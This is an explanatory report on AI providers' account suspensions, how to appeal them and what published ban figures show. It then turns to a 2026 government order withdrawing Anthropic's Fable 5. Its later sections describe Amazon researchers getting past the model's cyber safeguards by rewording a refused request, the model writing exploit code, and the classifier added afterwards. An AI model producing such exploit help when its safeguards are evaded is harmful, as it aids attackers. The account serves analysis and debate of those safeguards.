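If any keys still work, an administrator who can log in should replace those that might have leaked and lower the spending limits, particularly if a thief's activity caused the suspension. The agricultural company's administrators could not log in. A company in that position can stop its own spending by removing the keys from its software, but a thief's copy of a key would still work. Only the provider can then disable it, so the company's first message should ask for this.

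*Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately*, a blog post about the April cases, recommends separate administrator identities, spending alerts outside the provider's dashboard and independent key management. The agricultural company might have kept access to its API account if an administrator had used a login outside the Team plan. A business has to set this up beforehand, because opening a new login after a ban, or moving locked-out employees onto the working API account, can look like evasion. Continuing to run existing software on that account is easier to defend, but the company should mention it in the appeal.

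If the finance department blocks the payment card, it could make matters worse, since both Anthropic and OpenAI can suspend customers for unpaid bills. It is safer to keep paying and dispute the charges in writing, unless someone is spending the company's money with a stolen API key.

Accounts aren't always kept separate the way they were at the agricultural company. Vetalsmirnov reported in *Caught in a False-Positive Wave?* that a ban on an OpenAI API account also cut off a paid ChatGPT subscription, including access to its personal data and billing.

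### Look for the cause inside the company

The company should work out what changed in the days before the suspension. Common causes include a new product feature, a rewritten system prompt, a key that someone posted publicly and a program stuck in a loop. The company's log of blocked requests, if it keeps one, is a good place to start.

The chat product is harder to investigate because the suspension may also block access to the conversations. The administrator can ask colleagues what they were working on, and will get better answers by promising not to punish honest mistakes. Otherwise, an employee who tried to make the chatbot say something outrageous as a joke may keep quiet.

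If the company finds real misuse, it should disable the person or key responsible and tell the provider what it has done. Both providers' suspension clauses provide for restoring customers that have fixed the problem, so admitting the misuse may be the quickest way to regain access. If the company finds nothing, it should describe what it checked without guessing at what caused the flag. A guess that fertiliser triggered it, for example, could lead the reviewer to the wrong conversations.

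This work should take hours, since Belo's whole suspension lasted only about 15 hours. A company that spends a week perfecting its report goes without access in the meantime.

### Where to send the appeal

To ask Anthropic to restore an organisation, a user must currently first log in to Claude with the suspended account. A user whose own account is in good standing can then click "Request a review" next to the organisation on hold, which sends the case to Anthropic's Safeguards team. A user whose own account Anthropic has banned gets an appeal form instead. Neither company mentioned the review button in April, so Anthropic may have added it since.

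Anthropic warns that replies currently take longer than normal but doesn't say how long. Amir6 was told to expect about ten business days. Anyone who has received only a warning can dispute it by email, ideally before it becomes a suspension.

OpenAI asks customers to appeal through the link in the notification email. Those who cannot open the email can use its public appeal form, and those who never received the email can contact support through the chat in the help centre. *Billing and account appeal help*, a notice on OpenAI's community forum, also gives a support email address. The link is sometimes missing, as it was for the customer in *False Positive Account Deactivation*, who received only a general instruction to contact the help centre, replied to the notification and heard nothing. Someone on the forum explained that the forum generally does not handle problems with individual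 accounts.

Google puts an appeal link in its suspension notice. Microsoft usually emails Azure customers with a chance to explain before it restricts them, so whoever reads the account's email should treat that message as urgent.

| Provider | Where to start | If that doesn't work | What customers have reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Request a review" for an organisation on hold, or the appeal form for a banned user | The account manager, if there is one | No reply after a day and a half; an estimate of ten business days |
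| OpenAI | The link in the email | The public appeal form, the help chat or the support email address | Rejection within a day; a notice with no link |
| Google | The link in the notice | Cloud support or the account manager | Repeated appeals over several weeks without success |
| Microsoft, Azure | A reply to the warning email | An Azure support request or the account team | An answer on the public forum after 19 days |

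The Google reports come from individual users of its coding tools. One user, in *Antigravity / Gemini Code Assist Disabled (403 ToS Violation)*, first appealed in early March 2026, resubmitted the appeal several times and was still suspended in April. Paying cloud customers may get better service.

One person should file a single appeal for the whole organisation. If all 110 employees of the agricultural company had used their personal links, Anthropic's reviewers could have received 110 different theories about the same suspension. If the provider has also banned employees individually and requires separate forms, each employee can submit the same text and mention the main appeal.

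An organisation's first appeal may be its only one. In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, a developer in Kazakhstan reported that OpenAI deactivated his organisation on 30 March 2026 and denied his appeal within 24 hours. He said OpenAI never named a violation and told him it would consider no further appeals. We have only his side of the story, but it is a good reason to finish the basic checks before submitting an appeal.

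### What a useful appeal contains

Only about one in ten appeals to Anthropic succeeded in the first half of 2026, according to 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026). A good appeal lets a reviewer who doesn't know the company check its explanation in a few minutes. OpenAI asks for the user ID, the organisation ID, and relevant details of how the customer used the service and what it has done to solve the problem. If the customer suspects theft, OpenAI also asks for the dates and details of any unauthorised charges, including the last four digits of the card.

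A veterinary supplier might write the following, with invented details:

> We are appealing the suspension of our organisation (ID attached), which began on 4 May at 09:12 UTC. We sell medicines to about 400 veterinary practices. On 28 April we began using Claude to sort their questions, many of which mention anthrax and other animal diseases, and our traffic rose from about 900 requests a week to 6,000. We have read a random sample of 300 requests and found no misuse, and we found no unfamiliar use of our API keys. We attach ten typical requests with their IDs, and have switched the new feature off while you review the account. Please restore our access or tell us which rule and which requests concern you. Our API account is still active, but we cannot see its billing. Please restore our access to billing now, even if the review takes longer.

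The supplier describes the change in its traffic but does not claim to know why the provider suspended it. The provider's reviewer can compare the attached requests with the flagged ones. The supplier also asks for a small concession that the provider could grant immediately, which may be easier to get than full restoration.

The appeal should leave out anger, legal threats and the company's full logs. Botcrawl warns that a business uploading internal material to a Google Form shares it with Google as well as Anthropic, and loses control over how long anyone keeps it. For a bank or a clinic, that could break confidentiality rules. Such a company can submit a short redacted account and offer to send the rest through a secure channel. If it has approval for sensitive work, it should attach the approved application.

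Even a careful appeal can fail if the provider's reviewer sees only automated scores, or if nobody reads it. In July 2026, the customer in *Account Deactivated* appealed the same day OpenAI terminated access to its organisation, and OpenAI rejected the appeal without explanation. A customer whose appeal is rejected can still ask which rule it is accused of breaking, and should keep the rejection for its lawyers.

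### If nobody answers

A company with an account manager should call the manager as soon as it has filed the appeal and give them the reference number. Account managers usually cannot overturn a safety decision themselves, but they can tell the reviewers that the customer is a real business. A small company without one might try the salesperson who sold it the plan.

Customers who buy through a cloud company should contact whichever company imposed the suspension, the cloud company or the AI provider. For Claude in Amazon Bedrock, that is normally AWS. For Claude Platform on AWS, it is Anthropic, and AWS may be able to help with billing but not with the ban. A customer that contacts the wrong company can lose days while the two refer it to each other.

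Going public is a reasonable last resort, though the evidence for it is mixed. Belo and Steinberger got their accounts back soon after posting, but alpinisme's post had received no reported reply by the end of the discussion. Successful complaints attract more press coverage than ignored ones, so publicity probably looks more effective than it is. A public post should contain no keys, personal details or unredacted logs. The company should be fairly sure of its facts before posting, because its own customers will read that its AI provider has accused it of misuse.

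A formal notice under the contract creates a record that is harder for the provider to dismiss as a support request. The notice should identify the agreement, say when the suspension began, deny the violation or explain how the company fixed it, and ask for restoration by a specific date. It should also dispute any charges for the suspended period and ask the provider to preserve the relevant records. It needs to go to the address the contract gives for notices, since a message to the support desk may not count.

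The provider may ignore the deadline, because neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's standard suspension clause sets one. Customers should also be careful about relying on an Anthropic help page that promises a warning before suspension. According to *Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately*, that page deals with illegal content and requests to remove it, so the promise may not cover an ordinary business suspension. A lawyer should check the letter and the contract's arbitration clause before the customer threatens to sue.

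### When access returns

Some things may still not work after a customer can log in again. After OpenAI's mistaken suspensions, users could log in before OpenAI had finished sorting out subscriptions and credits. The customer should test its integrations, keys and stored conversations, compare its bills with its own logs, and replace any key that it could not control during the suspension.

The organisation should also ask the provider to confirm in writing that there was no violation and to remove the flags from its record. Otherwise the same harmless work could count against it again.

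## How often appeals succeed and what a fair process needs

Anthropic reversed about 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026, roughly one for every ten appeals. The totals it publishes every six months are the best public evidence on how an AI provider handles appeals, but they don't list businesses separately or show how often Anthropic bans customers by mistake.

### Anthropic's figures

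Anthropic (2026) reports the number of bans, appeals and overturns (bans reversed after an appeal). It rounds these totals, so percentages calculated from them are approximate.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturns as a share of appeals | Overturns as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
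| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, the number of bans rose almost eightfold and the number overturned rose about 25-fold. Anthropic published the figures without explaining the increase. The share of banned users who appealed hardly changed, so the success rate of appeals probably didn't rise just because people stopped sending hopeless ones. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to correct them. A single faulty batch of bans could also have caused much of the jump in overturned bans.

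The mix of bans may also have changed. Anthropic's report on late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and its report six months later (Anthropic, 2025) mentioned only violations of its usage policy. In January 2026, it added violations of its consumer terms, commercial terms and regional policy (Anthropic, 2026). Someone wrongly suspected of living in an unsupported country can often disprove it with a document, so more bans of this kind would lead to more successful appeals. But the January 2026 wording already applied to late 2025, when only 3.3% of appeals succeeded, so it cannot explain the jump by itself.

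### Why neither share is an error rate

More than 96% of the bans in early 2026 led to no appeal. Some of the banned users who didn't appeal knew they had broken the rules, some probably opened another account, and some innocent ones presumably gave up. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how large each group is.

The effect of this gap is easy to calculate. Let *w* be the share of bans that are mistaken, *a* the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and *s* the share of their appeals that succeed. If Anthropic overturns only mistaken bans, the overturned share of all bans equals *w* × *a* × *s*, so for early 2026

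*w* = 0.37% / (*a* × *s*).

The published totals fit two different error rates equally well. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, 0.37% of bans, or 42,000, were mistaken. If only one in five appealed and half of those won, 3.7% of bans, or about 420,000, were mistaken.

The success rate of appeals is just as ambiguous, because a provider can have a low rate either by being careful about whom it bans or by reviewing appeals poorly. A successful appeal also does not always mean the ban was a mistake, since a provider may restore a customer who broke a rule and then fixed the problem.

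Appeal figures also leave out errors that a provider finds itself. OpenAI's mistaken mass suspension on 5 June 2026 lasted under three hours, according to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). OpenAI restored the affected users as a group, so a count of successful appeals could omit most of them.

Anthropic's totals also combine very different customers. They include bans for misuse and unsupported locations, and probably many bans of fake accounts that spammers open in bulk. Banning one spammer's 10,000 fake accounts adds 10,000 correct bans and makes the whole system look more accurate.

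Suppose a provider's system bans 90% of abusive accounts and 0.1% of innocent ones (these numbers are invented), and that abuse is much rarer among verified businesses than among anonymous sign-ups.

| | 100,000 anonymous accounts | 100,000 verified businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive accounts | 5,000 | 50 |
| Correct bans | 4,500 | 45 |
| Wrongful bans | 95 | 100 |
| Wrongful share of all bans | 2% | 69% |

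The provider bans 0.1% of innocent customers in both groups. Despite this equal false-positive rate, a banned business is probably innocent, while a banned anonymous user almost certainly is not. A single figure covering both groups would show that about 4% of bans were wrongful, which would hardly help a suspended business judge its own case. For the same reason, Anthropic's 0.37% is not evidence that a particular company deserved its suspension.

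### What other companies publish

OpenAI's main transparency page, *Trust & transparency*, gives the number of government data requests and child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, but not the number of bans or appeals.

OpenAI also reports under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT and several other services but not the API, and refers readers to separate spreadsheets for the numbers. OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions in these reports, so its suspension totals would not be comparable with Anthropic's bans. OpenAI's EU report for 2024 includes a section on accuracy and possible errors but gives no error rate for bans. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) is similarly narrow, covering only some features of Claude.ai.

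Microsoft's *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* records 1,817 appeals about Bing's image and video generators in the first half of 2026, but not how many succeeded. Microsoft says it tracks how often Bing blocks too much, but the report omits the results. The separate Azure report for 2025, listed in Microsoft's *Report Summaries*, is more relevant to Azure customers. Google does not appear to publish ban or appeal totals for the Gemini API.

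Social media companies disclose more, and their users win appeals more often. The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users appealed internally. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, approved 42% of user appeals, rejected 48% and classed the other 10% as duplicates. If Anthropic's total includes duplicates, more than 10.6% of its appellants succeeded.

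This comparison doesn't prove that Anthropic treats appeals less fairly. Many social media appeals concern a single post, where reasonable people can disagree about the rule, while a ban on a network of fake accounts leaves less room for doubt.

### What a fair process needs

The most useful standards for judging an appeal process come from social media. A group of human rights organisations and experts launched the Santa Clara Principles in 2018 for platforms that remove posts or suspend accounts, and a broader coalition later expanded them. Google endorsed the original version. The Principles' *Toolkit for Social Media Companies* lists twelve platforms as supporters, not including Anthropic or OpenAI, and acknowledges that very few of the twelve kept their commitments.

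The principles were not written for business software, but most of what they require for suspensions applies to it.

| What to look for | What a good provider does | What Anthropic and OpenAI do |
|---|---|---|
| Specific reasons | Names the rule and identifies the content that broke it | Neither promises this for a suspension |
| Notice | Explains promptly how to appeal, in a form the customer can still read when locked out | Both use email, though some OpenAI users report receiving none |
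| Human review | Has someone new consider the case and any further evidence | OpenAI has said that a person reviews appeals; neither promises a new reviewer |
| Deadline | Gives a timeline and lets the customer track the appeal | Neither commits to a deadline |
| Independent second look | Lets an outside body examine the decision | Neither includes this in its ordinary appeal process |
| Published error rates | Reports how accurate its automated decisions are | Neither publishes an error rate for bans |

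OpenAI's pages differ on whether users will be given reasons. Its help page says the notice of a permanent closure contains the reason, but *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that OpenAI "may notify you with details and reasons".

Even when a provider gives a reason, the reason may be too vague to contest. 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) describes a security researcher, known online as log4j, whom OpenAI banned for "Cyber Abuse" on 23 October. He said he had only been examining the software on his own Samsung television. Eleven days later, after a public outcry, OpenAI apologised and wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account. An OpenAI researcher had meanwhile said that such blocks were mostly accidental, because the boundary is hard to draw.

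log4j could tell from the label what kind of misuse OpenAI suspected, but not in which conversations. A recruiter reports the same difficulty in *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*. The recruiter had been pasting in the résumés of professional computer security testers and guessed that these had caused the ban. OpenAI rejected the appeal with what looked like a form letter. If OpenAI had identified the text, the recruiter could have shown in one sentence that it was a job application.

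Customers often can't tell whether a person has read their appeal. 凤凰网's *ChatGPT突现账号停用风波 含200美元Pro用户在内多人被封* (2026) reports that one user, accused of links to a previously closed account, received a rejection about an hour after appealing. The user denied having any other account, but that is hard to prove without knowing which account OpenAI meant. The quick rejection made the user doubt that a person had decided the case, though a person could have done so within an hour.

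Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, was sure that no human had looked at the appeal and blamed the ban on the mass suspension in June. OpenAI staff replied that the ban came a day before the mass suspension and that a specialist team had reviewed it manually. Both sides may have been sincere. A provider could avoid this kind of dispute by addressing at least one fact from the appeal in its rejection instead of sending a form letter.

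OpenAI also told Madbaron that support could not reopen a final decision. But in *Account Deactivated*, OpenAI's support staff advised another user whose appeal had been rejected to submit a "reappeal", without saying how long it would take. A fair process would tell customers before they appeal whether they can appeal again.

Independent review can help, but only if the outside reviewer gets the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between social media platforms and users in the EU, accepted more than 5,000 requests to review suspended accounts, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The platforms supplied the content it needed in fewer than 150 of these cases. The centre disagreed with the platform in 35% of those cases, with rates ranging from 25% for TikTok to 45% for Facebook.

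When a platform supplies nothing, the centre decides for the user by default, but its decisions are not binding. Decisions take 65 days on average across all types of dispute, which is far too long for a company whose product has stopped working. An AI provider could send disputed business suspensions to a separate internal team within a day and reserve outside review for those that remain unresolved. The outside reviewer would need to be entitled to see the flagged text and required to keep it confidential.

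A provider could publish an error rate with comparatively little work. It could draw 1,000 business suspensions at random, including those that nobody appealed, and have people who don't know the original decisions review the evidence. If they found 20 mistakes, the true error rate would probably be between about 1.3% and 3.1%. The reviewers would also make mistakes, but the estimate would still be far more informative than the number of successful appeals.

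### The argument over giving reasons

Providers worry that explaining a suspension helps abusers. If an attacker sends 100 versions of a malware request and the provider quotes the 12 it flagged, the attacker learns that the other 88 got through. A provider that explains how it linked two accounts also shows a banned user how to hide the connection next time.

These are good reasons to keep detection methods secret, and sometimes to withhold the flagged requests, but much weaker reasons for refusing to name the rule a customer is accused of breaking. Anthropic's API already gives the category of most blocked requests, so an attacker can learn it within seconds of sending a request. Naming the same category in a suspension email would tell an attacker little more, but a company such as Belo would at least know where to start looking for the problem.

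A provider may have to stop an attack before anyone has time to write an explanation. That justifies sending the reasons a few hours after the suspension, but not withholding them altogether.

The volume of bans is a more serious practical obstacle, because nobody can write 11.4 million individual explanations in six months. But a provider could automatically include the rule and the dates in every notice, and have people write reasons only when someone appeals. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in early 2026. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take roughly 99,500 hours over six months, or the work of about 110 full-time reviewers. That would be a substantial but manageable cost for a company of Anthropic's size, and many appeals from obvious spammers would take less than 15 minutes.

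The Santa Clara Principles allow companies to withhold notice in some cases, such as spam, phishing or malware, if they set out these exceptions in their rules. AI providers should interpret the malware exception narrowly. A social network can usually treat a malicious file as abuse, but an AI provider's customers include people who analyse malware to stop it. If a provider withheld reasons whenever malware came up, it would give no explanation to many of the people it is most likely to misjudge.

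Explanations also help the provider. An innocent customer who knows which text caused the flag can supply the missing context, and the provider can use it to correct the filter. Without that information, customers have to guess, so their appeals take longer to read and are less likely to address the problem.

### Should verified businesses get different treatment?

A provider usually knows a verified business's legal name, payment history and purpose, and can often phone someone there. Abuse is probably rarer among these customers, so a larger share of the accusations against them will be wrong. A mistake can also stop dozens of people from working. Microsoft gives most Azure customers a chance to explain before it restricts them, which suggests that doing so is practical for a large provider.

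A verified account can still be abused. A thief can steal the company's API key, an employee can misuse the account, and a determined criminal can register a business. If verification protected customers from suspension, abusers would have a strong reason to obtain it. Providers should therefore apply the same rules to verified businesses and keep the power to stop an attack immediately, but they should change the procedure. Except in an emergency, the provider should call the business first, show it the flagged requests, and have a person decide before the whole organisation loses access.

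Such a system could easily favour large firms, as the approval schemes for sensitive work already do. But providers could let small firms and individuals qualify for better treatment in appeals by passing an identity check, which is how they can qualify for the lowest tier of Anthropic's cybersecurity programme. Providers should still tell people who decline the check which rule they are accused of breaking, and have a person read their appeal, because a freelancer with one paid account can lose their entire income to a mistaken ban.

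## When a model is withdrawn from every customer

An appeal can help only a customer who has been accused of something. On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off Fable 5, its most capable public model, for every customer, although it suspected none of them of misuse. It also switched off Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards available to a small group of security partners. The US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model, and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

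Government officials, not an automated filter, made this judgement, and it was about the model. They acted on a warning from Amazon that its researchers had found a jailbreak. Security specialists soon disputed whether the finding was dangerous, and one denied that it was a jailbreak.

### Four days on the market

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the launch several times and that the government had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

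That week, researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 and found a way past some of its safeguards against hacking. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and also resells its models. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and the matter might have stayed between the two companies. But on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy added that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him, not only Anthropic's. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

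The White House then asked the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, to help review the problem. The NSA said it believed someone could remove Fable 5's safeguards, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time, had 90 minutes to take both models down, and received no details of the threat. Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models.

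Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing anything, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision" (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026)). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote the next day that Amodei had refused to fix the problem. Both accounts could be honest, because officials may well hear a refusal when a company with a 90-minute deadline asks for more time.

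The order from the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to apply for a licence before providing either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was (News Times, 2026). Lutnick also warned of civil and criminal penalties. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

The part of the order covering foreigners inside the United States relies on the *deemed exports* rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as sending it to that person's home country. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Suppose a firm in Ohio has 200 employees, three of whom are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving the other 197, but only if it knew which three to block. An organisation account does not hold that information, and Anthropic had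 begun checking identity documents only for some users.

### What customers lost and what they got back

Anthropic's other models kept working, including Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model that most customers could still use. A business that could easily switch models lost some quality and perhaps an evening's work. Fable 5 had been available for less than four days, so few companies can have come to depend on it, and the same order six months later would have done far more damage.

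The security teams that used Mythos 5 probably lost more, because no other model would have done as well on many of their tasks. Anthropic had given them the model through Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations look for flaws in important software and repair them before criminals find them.

Customers got no useful notice. Anthropic apologised to them that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that it had to disable the models "abruptly". It had less than five hours between receiving the order and shutting the models down, so it could hardly have done much better. Its standard contract already allowed it to suspend a service that the law forbids it to provide.

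Anthropic did not mention refunds or compensation in that statement or in its announcement of the return on 30 June. When Fable 5 came back, subscribers on the Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise plans could use up to half of their weekly limit on it until 7 July, after which they needed usage credits. Anthropic did not describe this as compensation, and a subscriber who was away in the first week of July got nothing from it. API customers generally pay for what they use, so they would not have paid for Fable 5 while it was off, but they still had to do the work of moving their software to another model and back.

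An appeal form could not help any of these customers. Anthropic risked penalties if it restored a foreign user without a licence, and it could not tell American users from foreign ones, so it could not restore only the Americans. Only Anthropic could apply for the licence. A customer with a strong case, such as a hospital group using the model to repair its own systems, could at most ask its account manager to include it in any application.

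Some organisations got access back early. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He cited "significant progress" in the talks and wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place against diversion, the risk that the model would reach the wrong users. Anthropic describes the recipients only as a set of US organisations. The less protected model returned first. The government seems to have worried less about what Mythos 5 could do than about who would use it, and it could check a list of names.

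On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model (Cybersecurity News (2026)). Fable 5 returned the next day in Anthropic's own apps and on its API. Anthropic promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible", so customers who bought through them may have waited longer. Buying the same model from a second seller had protected nobody, because the order applied to the model wherever it ran.

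### Whether it was a jailbreak

Amazon's paper is not public. The fullest outside account of it comes from Katie Moussouris, after Anthropic sent her the paper and asked for her opinion. She runs Luta Security, helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty programme and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee.

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The prompt that alarmed the government was in effect "fix this code". The models then helped to produce scripts that tested the repairs. In her view, this was the work that defenders do every day rather than a bypass of the safeguards, and nobody could remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing software. Lyons (2026) asked the administration to respond for an article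 in The Register, *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt*, but had received no answer when it was published.

Anthropic's position was slightly different, and it changed. On 12 June, it described a "potential" narrow jailbreak that had turned up a few minor flaws, all already known. On 30 June, it accepted that Amazon had found a way to bypass the safeguards. It also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail its first statement had left out.

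Part of the dispute is over what counts as a jailbreak. By Moussouris's own account, Fable 5 refused one request about the code but answered a milder one that led to much the same information. That probably meets the usual definition. But a user can get past the safeguards and reach only the safety margin, where little is dangerous. Whether the customer in Ohio should have lost the model therefore depends on what Amazon's researchers obtained, rather than on whether their method is called a jailbreak.

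Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Those that found the same flaws included Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried, at least eight in all, could also write the same demonstration of the exploit, even Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap Claude model. If these results are right, the order did not keep this particular help from foreign hackers, who could have got it from Kimi.

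Anthropic had a lot at stake in these tests, and it chose the outside expert who backed it. Its results are still good evidence, because the government had Amazon's report and could have repeated the tests on the same public models. The open letter that more than 100 security leaders signed that weekend is weaker evidence than it looks. Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues had not read the paper, so the letter is evidence of their views on taking tools from defenders but doesn't help establish whether Amazon's finding was serious.

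The exploit is awkward for Anthropic because the company's list of what Fable 5's filters should stop, published after the model returned, puts writing exploits under "high-risk dual use", a category it expects to block. Moussouris would answer that the script that proves a repair works is often the same one that proves the flaw existed. Both points can be true, since the filters seem to have missed something they were meant to block, but it was of little value to an attacker.

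### What the officials feared

The comparison with weaker models does not address the government's main worry. Anthropic itself describes the model underlying both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 relied on safeguards to keep the public from using that ability. Officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past them within days, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop. On this view, the first breach matters little for being trivial, because the danger is in what a later one could expose. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. That may be why Amodei did not persuade officials by pointing to those models.

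This is a serious argument, but it needs evidence that a small breach leads to a large one. A filter that fails on a borderline request can still block a dangerous one. Before the launch, Anthropic and outside testers, including the US government, spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many specialists believe that no developer can build those yet, so a government that applied this standard consistently would have to ban every model.

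The NSA's findings could change this assessment. Its experts may have discovered a way to remove the safeguards more broadly, or they may only have confirmed that Amazon's method worked. These two possibilities lead to opposite conclusions about the order. Officials felt they had "proof", but the analysis is secret.

Officials also worried about China, including about distillation, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. But Anthropic already barred customers in China, and the order also cut off allies, so the government may simply have stopped trusting Anthropic to choose its users. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for the earlier Mythos model and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company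 that officials suspected of ties to China. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's finding may have prompted the order without being the main reason for it.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that pausing or fixing the model would have avoided the order. Senior officials called the controls a last resort, according to Fortune (2026). The criticism of how Anthropic behaved that Friday may be fair, but it is a poor reason to withdraw the model from customers who were not involved in the discussions.

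Anthropic and the administration were already in a dispute over military uses of Claude, and earlier in the year the government had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models. Sacks wrote that the administration valued Anthropic's technology and denied any connection (Tom's Hardware), and no public evidence disproves his denial.

On the public evidence, Amazon's finding did not justify withdrawing the model from everyone, though the secret evidence might. The officials had little time to weigh a risk they thought could be enormous, but they could have given Anthropic a weekend to test the claim. Instead, the two sides examined it together after the models were already off.

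### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lawyers also questioned whether Commerce had the power to issue the order. US export rules let the department tell a single company, in a private letter, that it needs a licence for something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter to Anthropic odd in several ways. Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet restricted people from every country. He did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

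The essay's main objection is that letting someone use Fable 5 does not "release" its technology. Giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the company releases the technology itself. A Fable 5 user gets answers to questions but never sees the model's source code or its weights (the learned numbers that make it work). The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it stated in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release.

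Commerce's best reply is probably that access might amount to a slow release of the technology through distillation, since someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train another model to imitate it. The essay's counterargument is that skilled people can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, but the rules do not count sharing the finished program with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

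Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". In an 18 June letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress asked Commerce to identify its legal authority and say whether it had followed the required consultation and public notice process. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which ended the disruption but left the legal question unresolved.

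If access is an export, Commerce could withdraw another company's model from its customers in the same way, by private letter. One person told Axios that the order had created "a de-facto licensing regime". An official said that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration first.

### The new filter

To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained another classifier to detect the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. In the remaining cases, Anthropic expects the answer to be too vague to help an attacker.

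An attacker can try more than once, of course. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

A filter that blocks one wording will usually block similar ones, so real attempts are not independent. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule also helps it catch repeated attempts, although a careful attacker could spread them over several accounts.

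Requests that the new classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, which, by Anthropic's own tests, could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. Unless a separate safeguard on Opus 4.8 stops it, a blocked attacker still gets the answer. The classifier may still be useful if Amazon's technique could have led to things that only Fable 5 can do, as the officials feared. If Anthropic is right that it could not, the classifier added almost no security.

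Anthropic warned that the classifier would flag programmers' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to block the behaviour would weaken the model for defence, because the blocked requests and the useful ones are so alike. Anthropic has shown that it can block the technique, but its warning about false positives suggests that she was right about the effect on defensive work. A software company that tried Fable 5 in its first week and again in July may have found it less likely to help with the same bugs.

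Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is correct, one part of the department thought highly of safeguards that another part had treated as inadequate.

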